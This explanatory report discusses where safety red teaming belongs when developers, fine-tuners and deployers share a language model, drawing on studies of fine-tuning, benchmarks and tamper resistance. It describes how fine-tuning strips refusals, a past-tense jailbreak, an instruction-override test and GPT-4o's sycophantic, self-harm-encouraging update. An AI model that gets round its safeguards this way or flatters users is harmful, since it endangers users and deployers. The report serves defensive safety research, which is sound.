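# Where in the AI value chain to do safety red teaming when models are fine-tuned

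## Who handles a model between training and use, and what red teaming is

Red teaming an AI system means deliberately searching for inputs or situations in which it behaves harmfully. Companies that train large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text) do this before they release a model, and much of the public discussion of AI safety testing is about this stage. But other companies often build on a released model. One may train it further on its own data, and another may connect it to databases and offer it to customers. Policy researchers call this sequence of organisations the AI value chain, and failures can enter at any stage.

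### Developer, fine-tuner, deployer

The developer is the organisation that trains a general model and first releases it, as Meta did with its Llama models and DeepSeek did with R1. A fine-tuner takes a released model and trains it further on its own data. A deployer uses a model in a product or service, whether or not anyone has altered it.

Other writers divide the value chain differently. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) also includes suppliers of computing power and data, sites that host models, app stores and users. It defines a "downstream developer" as anyone who modifies another organisation's model. This covers fine-tuners, but also people who only write a scaffold, the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools and passes text between steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026)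 uses "AI developer" for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts a model or system, and legal definitions differ again. Narrower terms are more useful for testing, because they separate firms that change a model's parameters, and so need to check the effects of that change, from firms that only build software around the model.

One organisation can hold several roles. OpenAI trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT, so it is both a developer and a deployer. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters takes a strong model that somebody else released and trains it further, in several stages, on company data. This makes Thomson Reuters a fine-tuner, and also a deployer when it uses the result in its own products. Fine-tuners are numerous because the work is cheap. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that fine-tuning typically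 costs less than 1 per cent of the original training. They also report that Hugging Face, a website where people share models, hosted over 900,000 by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones.

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a general-purpose model for anyone to download. A medical-software firm fine-tunes it on patient messages and clinic staff's replies so that it sounds like an experienced receptionist or nurse. A group of clinics then buys the fine-tuned model, gives it access to patient records and the appointment book, and lets patients write to it. Real models like the firm's include MedGemma, OpenBioLLM and Meditron3, which are all medical versions of general models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared such models with their general counterparts and found that some had become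 less safe and at least one safer.

### What the next organisation receives

How much a fine-tuner or deployer can change, and how much the developer can still see, depends on the form of release. Bengio and colleagues list seven forms, ranging from models that no outsider can access to models published with all their data and code. The main distinction for testing is whether the next organisation gets the parameters, a service that alters them on its behalf, or neither.

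With an open-weight model, such as the one in the clinic example, anyone can download the numerical parameters (the "weights") and alter them. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies or make anyone install a corrected version, and it can see little of what people do with the model. But Williams and colleagues point out that a fine-tuner who holds the weights may be better able to find and repair damage from its own changes than one who works through a remote service.

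In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer supplies the training data and the provider trains the model on its own machines. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as large companies that offered this or had announced plans to. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 as their example of a model that customers can fine-tune, but OpenAI is now closing its self-serve programme. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's notice page for customers, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026 and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027, though models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. Other services fine-tune open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes one that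 offers models from several developers, with between 4 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The customer writes the training procedure and supplies the data, and the company manages the hardware. The host of such a service is often not the model's developer, which adds a fourth organisation to the chain.

In the simplest arrangement, plain access, the customer sends text to a finished model and gets text back, usually through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls another. The customer can write standing instructions, connect tools and add filters, but can't change the model's parameters. The clinics could have built their assistant this way, without a fine-tuner. That would have left the model's safety training intact, but the patient records and the booking tool would have been just as new to the model.

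### How a model learns to refuse, and what fine-tuning is

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but has not been trained to decline requests, so it continues a request for instructions on making a chemical weapon as it would any other text.

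The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant and produces most of its safety behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with the answer the developer wants, and training raises the probability of that answer piece by piece. If the examples include dangerous requests paired with polite refusals, the model becomes likely to refuse dangerous requests. In preference training, people, or another model standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns these judgments into a reward for the model's outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward and trains the model directly on the compared answers.

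A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. The model learns to refuse during training, and this tendency is stored in the same parameters as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not in a list of forbidden subjects. It extends, imperfectly, to requests that never appeared in training. A filter is a separate program that checks the text going into or coming out of the model, and whoever runs an open-weight model can leave it off.

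Fine-tuning here means further training a released model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The medical-software firm uses the same techniques as the developer did, on the same parameters, but with patient messages instead of the developer's examples. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. The released, safety-trained model the firm started with is the reference model, and anyone can measure the change by comparing the fine-tuned model with it.

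Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a great deal of computer memory, and many fine-tuners use a cheaper method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W$. The model then computes with

$$W' = W + BA$$

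Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, the fine-tuner trains 131,072 numbers, under 1 per cent of the original count. LoRA determines only which numbers training changes, so it works with both supervised and preference training. As long as the add-on stays in a separate file, removing it restores the reference model exactly.

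A small add-on can make a large difference. The product $BA$ can alter every entry of $W$, and the effects can extend to tasks very different from the one the model was fine-tuned for. Thomson Reuters tried fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning before moving to heavier methods, and Lorica reports that the models improved at the target tasks while other capabilities deteriorated.

All these methods are in common use. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small open-weight models on Hugging Face. The sample it selected for closer study included models made with supervised fine-tuning, LoRA and preference training. Some were made for purposes such as coding and security work, and others to remove refusals.

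### Red teaming and safety benchmarks

The American military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for a group that modelled Soviet behaviour against a blue team representing the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). Computer security specialists borrowed the term for staged attacks on a company's own systems. In a typical AI exercise, the testers know what the model is not supposed to do and try different approaches until it does it, using the result of each attempt to choose the next. They may pose as a worried parent, switch languages, or spread a request over ten innocent-looking messages.

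A safety benchmark lacks that freedom because it is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that such tests typically run automatically. For example, a benchmark might contain 500 harmful requests and a rule for deciding whether each reply counts as compliance. A model that complies with 15 of them has a harmful compliance rate of 3 per cent. The main advantage of a benchmark is that the medical-software firm can put the same 500 requests to the reference model and to its own version and compare the rates. However, the requests cover only what their writers thought of. The scoring rule can also mislead. Most studies of attacks on models equate safety with refusal, an assumption that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes as increasingly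 in question. A patient who asks how many painkillers are dangerous may need an answer, but a model that refuses to give one would still score as safe.

In all six industry exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, red teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But the results depend heavily on who the red teamers are and how much time they have. Some paid members of the public, working under time pressure, kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and avoided harder ones. The number of failures a red team finds also does not show how often ordinary users would encounter them, because red teamers do not behave like ordinary users.

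In practice, testers now use one model to generate attacks and another to judge whether they succeeded, and report the share that did as an "attack success rate". Chouldechova and colleagues observe that this blurs the line between red teaming and benchmarking. A workable rule is to call an exercise a benchmark if its prompts were fixed before anyone saw the model's replies, even if its organisers call it red teaming.

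People disagree about what red teaming means in AI. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote up a December 2024 workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and industry. CSET calls the definition "fuzzier" in AI than in computer security, and the participants acknowledged that the field had no best practices. They generally agreed that red teaming involves playing the adversary, but CSET notes that some practitioners dispute even this, because they say the term now covers safety tests in which nobody imitates an attacker. The survey by Feffer and colleagues had found similar variation in published work. It covered 104 research papers besides the six exercises, and the work differed in its purpose, what exactly the testers examined, the setting, and what people did with the results. In 20 of the papers people attacked by hand, and in 42 they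 also used AI. The rest used automated search or targeted a particular weak point, such as a step in the training.

Later work has not settled what red teaming is. In the interviews in *Organization Matters* (2025), some contractors think of it as simulated attack, while a risk manager compares it to moderating content in advance. One tester described discussions limited to an assigned list of keywords rather than an open search. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria, and repeated others' concern that some exercises are more for show than for protection.

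This is a practical problem for organisations further along the value chain. The medical-software firm learns almost nothing from reading that the developer "red-teamed" its model unless it also knows which risks the testers looked for, how long they spent and which version they tested. Feffer and colleagues list the version, "including fine-tuning details", among the first things to establish before any exercise. Even a thorough exercise can prove only that a weakness exists, not that there are none, as CSET stresses, and its results are a snapshot of one model under particular conditions. The firm's fine-tuned version is a different model, and the conditions change again when clinics use it. CSET adds that most exercises examine a model by itself, apart from the services it will exchange data with.

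### Who should look for what

Each organisation in the clinic example lacks something that another has. The firm may know little about how the developer built the model or which safeguards it relied on. The developer cannot foresee every way that thousands of strangers will use its weights. Williams and colleagues fairly describe this as "distributed responsibility", but when responsibility is distributed, each organisation can assume that another has done the checking.

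Suppose a patient asks the clinics' assistant for her husband's test results and it reads them out. The developer had no patient records to test with, and the firm never connected the model to any. The clinics did, but they may well have assumed that a model sold for medical use had already passed safety tests. Or suppose the assistant tells another patient how to make a nerve agent, which the reference model would have refused to do. The clinics have no chemists and would not have thought to test for this. Which of the three should test for which failures, and when should they do it between the model's first release and its first use by a patient?

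## Sorting risks by the stage at which they can be seen

To divide the testing between the developer, the medical-software firm and the clinics, someone first has to list what could go wrong and work out at which stage a tester could see each failure. In the clinic example, a tester can find the nerve-agent instructions in the released model, but can find the leaked test results only in the clinics' finished assistant. *AI Safety* (2026) calls failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal "model-level", and weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight through which it acts "system-level". Many risks do not fit neatly into either category, and researchers disagree about how much a test of the model alone can reveal.

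### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, safety depends on the setting in which people use the model. A tester therefore has to specify a setting before judging whether a model is safe. They were challenging the assumption that one can tell whether a model is safe by examining it on its own, which they thought people in AI rarely state. Companies that red-team their models before release rely on this assumption, as do policymakers who look for a training compute threshold above which models become dangerous.

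Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a malicious link or file. In their own small tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person from public information. But the text of a phishing email is ordinary. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never shows to the model. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, which would block legitimate marketing emails too.

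The same problem arises in two other cases. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, so a model that never helped such a person would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading framing afterwards. Better safety training cannot solve this problem, because the model would still lack information about the user's intent. Developers may eventually fix jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, but that would not stop the phisher, who can get help without using one.

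Narayanan and Kapoor limited the claim mainly to misuse, including non-malicious misuse such as cheating on homework. They thought it applied less strongly to bias, toxic language, accidents and manipulated inputs, and they set aside people's over-reliance on flawed legal or medical advice. Within misuse, they made exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally made a third exception for non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They added that refusing to produce any nudes is still a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails is hard to justify. They considered the red teaming of models too narrow, but not useless.

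They made four recommendations:

- Defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, at the places where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses catch phishing whoever wrote it.
- Assessors should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. By this measure Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open-weight models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws and substantial risk in non-consensual intimate imagery. The first judgement concerned the models of early 2024, and assessors would have to make it afresh for current ones.
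- Red teams should stop asking whether people can misuse a model, because they always can, and should give early warning of what attackers have newly become able to do.
- Outsiders should lead this work. A developer that builds the best possible hacking system around its own model may discover a danger that it cannot remove and would rather not know about.

In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought they had made a number of important points, but argued that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use. He wrote that choosing between them takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

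The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss where anyone can answer a safety question, while O'Keefe discusses where it makes sense to act on one. The withdrawn exception shows that these places can differ, since a model cannot establish whether someone consented to an image, yet its developer may sensibly train it to refuse all such images. The position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) supports O'Keefe with a different argument. It distinguishes alignment, which often depends on context and preferences, from hard limits on what a system may do even when someone is trying to force it. It recommends placing such limits in the training data, the model's parameters and the surrounding software, because each of these controls fails in its own way when used alone.

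### Four risks compared

Dangerous capabilities fit O'Keefe's view best. Whether a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent depends mostly on what it learned in training, and not at all on the clinics' appointment book. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on such questions "upstream" safety. Its examples include Google DeepMind's thresholds for biological threats, automated cyber-attacks, faster AI research and models that acquire resources to run more copies of themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly object that a capability is not yet a harm, because the attacker also needs a laboratory and materials. But a tester can measure the capability without knowing who the attacker will be. Their own call for early warning is a call for such tests, provided the testers give the model the tools an attacker would have. The remaining disagreement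 is about who should run the tests and what to conclude from them.

Some offensive content is harmful in every setting, and the developer can test for it before release. Whether other content counts as a failure depends on the setting. A frank description of genital symptoms is useful in the clinics' assistant but out of place in a reading app for six-year-olds. The developer can measure how readily its model produces such text, but only the deployer can decide how much is acceptable.

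The setting in which a model is used can change how biased its decisions are. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started from a common hiring test, in which a model reads CVs that differ only in a name suggesting race or gender and decides whom to interview. With an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed minimal bias, so a developer that ran only this test would have reported that they were fair. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men, even though the anti-bias instructions were still in place.

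A tester needed a realistic setting to see the bias, but an effective repair was inside the model. Karvonen and Marks found the patterns in the models' internal activity that correspond to race and gender, and shifted each to a neutral midpoint while the model was running. This reduced the bias to under 1 per cent in most cases and below 2.5 per cent in all of them. Employers have the cruder option of deleting names from CVs. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a bias towards women in five models that scored Japanese-format CVs. Telling the models to disregard name and gender did not remove it, but deleting the name removed nearly all of it. Deletion will not always be enough, since Karvonen and Marks found that models could also infer race from a college affiliation.

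Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mostly doesn't cover bad medical advice, and they accept that studying models makes sense where people rely on flawed answers. If a model gives the wrong maximum dose of a painkiller, the answer is wrong for every patient, and either the developer or the medical-software firm can find the error. But accurate advice can still harm the person who follows it, and testers who look only at the question and the answer will miss this.

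### The same model in different settings

In *SAGE*, a framework for automated safety testing developed at Microsoft, Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a self-harm test that gives one result for a plain chatbot and another for a cooking assistant. They give no failure rates for this single example, but their main experiment provides rates for different applications. They used standing instructions to turn each of seven models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2, into a plain chatbot, a medical specialist or a financial specialist. For each application, they generated 100 opening questions on each of three harms: sexual content, misinformation and violence. Another model then played the user, with one of 32 personalities, in conversations of at most five to seven turns. GPT-4o judged whether any reply was harmful.

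Across 6,300 conversations, the plain chatbots produced something harmful in 11.0 per cent, the medical specialists in 6.3 per cent and the financial specialists in 3.6 per cent. The differences were largest for sexual content, at 23.6, 11.2 and 7.4 per cent. This is the opposite of what one would expect if building an application only added risk. Jindal and colleagues suggest that the specialists kept more closely to their subjects. However, each application had its own opening questions, which may explain part of the difference. The applications also consisted only of instructions, with no patient records or booking tools to misuse. Still, the results give deployers reason to distrust the plain model's score as an estimate for their own product, since it can overstate the risk as well as understate it.

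When Jindal and colleagues asked the models only the opening questions, with no follow-up, 3.4 per cent of the replies were harmful, about half the rate for whole conversations. This gap has nothing to do with the stage of testing, because a developer can hold a long conversation as easily as a deployer can. The developer's testers can therefore miss failures that they could have found.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) kept the model's answer the same and changed what the assessor knew about the user. They wrote six questions on each of eight themes in health and personal finance, based on what people ask on Reddit, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation.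 Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and again when given a client's profile.

The average score for highly vulnerable clients fell by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe", for all three models in both subjects. GPT-5's health advice went from 5.08 to 3.03. Averages rose slightly for clients with low vulnerability. One of the invented clients was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia and asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model recommended a calorie deficit, weighing herself once or twice a week and measuring her waist. A warning for people with a history of disordered eating came only at the end. This advice is reasonable for most people but could cause her to relapse.

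The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The instructions for the second scoring let the judge subtract a point for clients with several vulnerabilities and add one for clients with strong resources, so the scoring rule itself may account for up to half of the drop. Kempermann and colleagues also did not check the scores against human experts' scores. In a second experiment, they included one, three or five facts about the client in the question so that the model could take them into account. With five facts, the scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about a point remained.

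This risk can be seen before deployment. Kempermann and colleagues found it in general models, with no product around them, by inventing users. But there are too many possible users and uses for a developer to invent them all. McDermid and colleagues describe the same problem in traditional safety engineering, where some standards let a manufacturer assess a component "out of context", before anyone knows what it will go into. One of them had advised on an electric car motor that could drive a single wheel, the rear axle or several wheels separately. Analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing the actual car. Like the carmaker, the clinics know the specific use. They know that their patients include teenagers with eating disorders, and they don't have to consider users such as day traders.

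The same action may also be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophe in another, as researchers agreed at a workshop described in *Science of Safe AI* (2025). Their example is a robot that spills water in a laboratory or in the home of a person who needs assistance.

Some failures appear only when the parts of a system are combined. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine an employee who tells her company's mental health chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply to match. Her momentary stress leads to a formal report to her employer. This can happen without any part obviously malfunctioning, and each organisation normally sees only the part it runs. Testing the finished chatbot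 would reveal the false alarm but, as Neumann and Singh point out, would not explain what caused it.

### A rule for placing tests

These cases suggest testing for each failure at the earliest stage where it is visible and where the result will still hold after later changes. When testing happens early, one organisation's work can serve everyone further along the chain, and faults are easier to trace because fewer parts are involved. Unless both conditions are met, a clean result can give false reassurance, either because the failure was not yet visible or because a later organisation changed the behaviour that was tested.

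The second condition is harder to check. New instructions or tools can invalidate a test result, as fine-tuning can, and some results are unreliable even when nobody changes the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to bypass a model's safety training.

Testing only finished products could avoid the problem, but each deployer would then have to check the general model as well as the application, repeating much of the same work in every product. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) partly support this approach in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*. They argue that requirements and tests belong to the application, because software that grants loans has to meet a higher standard of fairness than software that inspects factory parts. But they treat whether the general model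 is trustworthy as a separate question from whether the application built on it does its own job correctly.

Some invented figures show how much that repetition could cost. Suppose that a developer can test for a certain failure for \$200,000, and that 1,000 deployers could each test for it in their own products for \$5,000. If every deployer runs its own test, the total is \$5 million. If the developer tests once and the result holds for everyone, the total is \$200,000. Now let $k$ be the number of deployers for whom the developer's result still holds after fine-tuning and other changes. The remaining deployers have to test for themselves, so the saving from the developer's test is

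$$\text{saving} = 5{,}000\,k - 200{,}000$$

| Deployers for whom the result still holds (invented figures) | Total cost with the developer's test | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | \$200,000 | \$4.8 million |
| 500 | \$2.7 million | \$2.3 million |
| 200 | \$4.2 million | \$800,000 |
| 40 | \$5 million | nothing |
| 0 | \$5.2 million | a loss of \$200,000 |

On these figures, the developer's test pays for itself if the result still holds for more than 40 out of 1,000 deployers. The formula assumes that each deployer can find out at no cost whether the result holds for its product. If finding out costs each of them \$1,000, the scheme costs another \$1 million and breaks even only at 240 deployers. A cheap and reliable check after fine-tuning is therefore valuable, because without one a deployer has to choose between trusting an old result and paying for the full test.

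The cost comparison is also relevant only to failures that both organisations can see, because the two kinds of test are often not interchangeable. A clinic with \$5,000 cannot hire chemists to judge whether instructions for a nerve agent would work, and a thousand clinics each spending that much would still not produce one competent test. The developer could spend \$200,000 on testing without learning how one clinic has set the permissions on its patient records.

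### The clinic example by stage

In the clinic example, the rule sometimes puts a test later than visibility alone would. The developer can see a wrong painkiller dose, but the firm then trains the model on replies from clinic staff, which may change what it says about doses, so the firm should run the main test. Under this rule, one risk has no useful test before launch, namely a message that looks harmless to everyone who examines it, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example. In the table, "partly" means that a tester can find some cases by inventing users or settings.

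| What could go wrong | Developer, before release | Medical-software firm, after fine-tuning | Clinics, with the product assembled | Where the main test belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives working instructions for a nerve agent | Visible | Visible, but the firm has no chemists | Visible, but the clinics have no chemists | Developer; the firm checks that refusals still hold |
| It produces sexual content about a child | Visible | Visible | Visible | Developer; the firm repeats the test |
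| It carries out harmful requests that the reference model refused | Does not exist yet | Visible by comparison with the reference model | Visible, but hard to trace to its cause | Firm |
| It gives a wrong maximum dose | Visible, but fine-tuning may change the answer | Visible | Visible | Firm |
| It gives ordinary weight-loss advice to a patient recovering from anorexia | Partly | Partly | Visible, because the clinics know their patients | Clinics, with patient profiles from the firm |
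| It offers earlier appointments to patients with certain names | Partly | Partly | Visible under the real booking rules | Clinics |
| It reads out another patient's test results | Not visible | Not visible | Visible | Clinics |
| It writes a harmless-looking message that someone uses to defraud patients | Not visible in the text | Not visible in the text | Not visible in the text, though account records may show a pattern | None before launch; email filters and monitoring in use |

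## What the developer should test before release

The developer is mainly responsible for testing for two of the failures in the clinic example: instructions for a nerve agent and sexual content about a child. The medical-software firm and the clinics can type the same dangerous requests into the model, but they may learn little from the replies, because a refusal doesn't show how much the model knows. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave long questions about producing a biological weapon to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. With its safety training intact, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. An internal copy that they had trained to stop refusing and to be better at biology beat the human experts' score of roughly 20 per cent.

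A developer can make such a copy of any of its models, but outsiders usually can't do this with a hosted model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) had no versions without safeguards when they compared four hosted models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* for FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security research group. They had to use chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal, and they recommend that developers give government testing institutes access to the unprotected versions. Outsiders can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model themselves, but only after it is released, so their results come too late to affect the release.

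The tests also need specialist work that a group of clinics could not organise. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, experts with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used and that nobody could find online. They then introduced an error into each, described the failed experiment and asked what had gone wrong. Twelve other experts answered some of the questions to provide a human score for comparison.

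Finally, the developer can still change the model or hold it back. Some changes are possible only at this stage, such as removing hazardous material from the pre-training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model over ten times as resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning as safeguards added later did. But when OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. The developer therefore has to test whether its own filtering worked.

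The influential paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Toby Shevlane and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers should test whether a model has capabilities that could cause extreme harm and whether it tends to use them harmfully. A developer that lets others alter its model also has to estimate how dangerous the model could become after those changes. A sensible order is to measure dangerous capabilities with the safeguards off, then behaviour with the safeguards on, and then the effect of deliberate modification.

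### Measuring behaviour with the safeguards on

The result of the second measurement depends heavily on the test prompts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all of gpt-oss-120b's replies to an older set of requests about non-violent wrongdoing followed the company's content rules. On a newer set of longer, less direct conversations in the same category, only 69 per cent did. OpenAI said that its recent models did so well on the older set that it no longer gave a useful signal, and that it planned to stop publishing those results.

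OpenAI also tested whether users could override a model's standing instructions, which the clinics would use to keep their assistant to medical matters. In one test, a user tries to make the model say "access granted" when its instructions forbid this. The larger gpt-oss model followed its instructions 78 per cent of the time and the smaller one 64 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for o4-mini, which OpenAI hosted itself. Written instructions therefore give a deployer weaker protection on the gpt-oss models than on o4-mini.

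### Why the two figures belong together

A low harmful compliance rate can mean either that a capable model refuses reliably or that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. Bowen and colleagues therefore argue that developers should publish test results both with and without safeguards. In July 2025 they found that most developers published only one or neither. OpenAI had reported both for o1, Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1.

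Their own comparison shows what is lost. They measured each model's accuracy on the mild chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make and counted how often the model complied. The fourth column of the table is the product of the two figures. The last column is what that product would be if the safeguards failed completely and the model's knowledge stayed the same.

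| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests | Product, safeguards on | Product if safeguards failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | At most about 11% | 70–75% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | 35–38% | 70–75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | At most about 8% | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | At most about 7% | 45% |

o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are similar in compliance, but a thief who stole the parameters of both would get considerably more from o1. Bowen and colleagues concluded that o1 appeared safe to offer as a hosted service as long as OpenAI kept its parameters secure. They chose their cut-offs for "high" knowledge and compliance arbitrarily, to illustrate the method, and all four models are now old.

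The same group turned the product into a general measure. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as its accuracy $A$ on questions about hazardous knowledge multiplied by its rate of compliance $C$ with dangerous requests. The safety gap is the amount by which this product rises when someone removes the safeguards:

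$$\text{safety gap} = A_{\text{off}}\,C_{\text{off}} - A_{\text{on}}\,C_{\text{on}}$$

If removing the safeguards leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, both accuracies equal $A$ and the gap is $A\,(C_{\text{off}} - C_{\text{on}})$. For example, suppose removing them raises compliance from 10 to 90 per cent. A small model with 40 per cent accuracy then has a gap of 0.32, and a large one with 80 per cent accuracy has a gap of 0.64, even though both refuse equally often with their safeguards in place. Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and found that the larger models knew more about hazardous biology and had wider gaps.

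The measure is crude. On questions with four possible answers, a model that knows nothing but always complies would still score 0.25 by guessing. Choosing the correct answer from a list is also easier than guiding someone through an experiment. Removing the safeguards may also damage the model's knowledge, so a tester has to measure accuracy again afterwards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 59 to 18 per cent when the researchers made it as compliant as they could. Such a model would comply with almost any request but would be much less useful to an attacker.

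### When anyone can download the weights

For a hosted model, the result measured with safeguards on describes what most users will encounter, and the developer can add filters, watch for misuse and correct mistakes after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After the release, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. A developer can still publish filters and corrected versions of an open-weight model, but users can choose not to use them.

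Refusals are harder to remove than filters, but further training can remove them too. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of open-weight text models altered to stop them refusing. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tried to measure how well refusals hold up. They modified each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families in nine ways, from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data to deliberate attacks. For each pairing of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. They rated replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

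All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under the worst modification. Five of them were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. One of these lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its general knowledge score had already dropped from about 45 to 18 per cent before anyone attacked it. Most of the models had at most 8 billion parameters. A more limited trial on two larger ones gave no sign that size helps. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its smaller relative under the same kind of attack.

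These results don't show that tamper resistance is impossible, and they cover only defences that work by refusal. But there is another reason to distrust a developer's own claims about such defences. Casper and colleagues note that inventors often report that their methods withstand hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best have lasted only several hundred steps in other people's tests. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore assume that some users will have a version that never refuses. The decision then depends on what that version could do, including after further training in a dangerous subject.

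### OpenAI's worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues tried to answer this question for gpt-oss-120b before its release. They played the role of an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They used OpenAI's best internal training methods to train one copy to do as well as possible in biology with a web browser, and another in hacking exercises. OpenAI did not release either copy.

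They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. They used o3 to gauge whether gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They used the open-weight models to gauge marginal risk, or how much the release would add to what attackers could already download.

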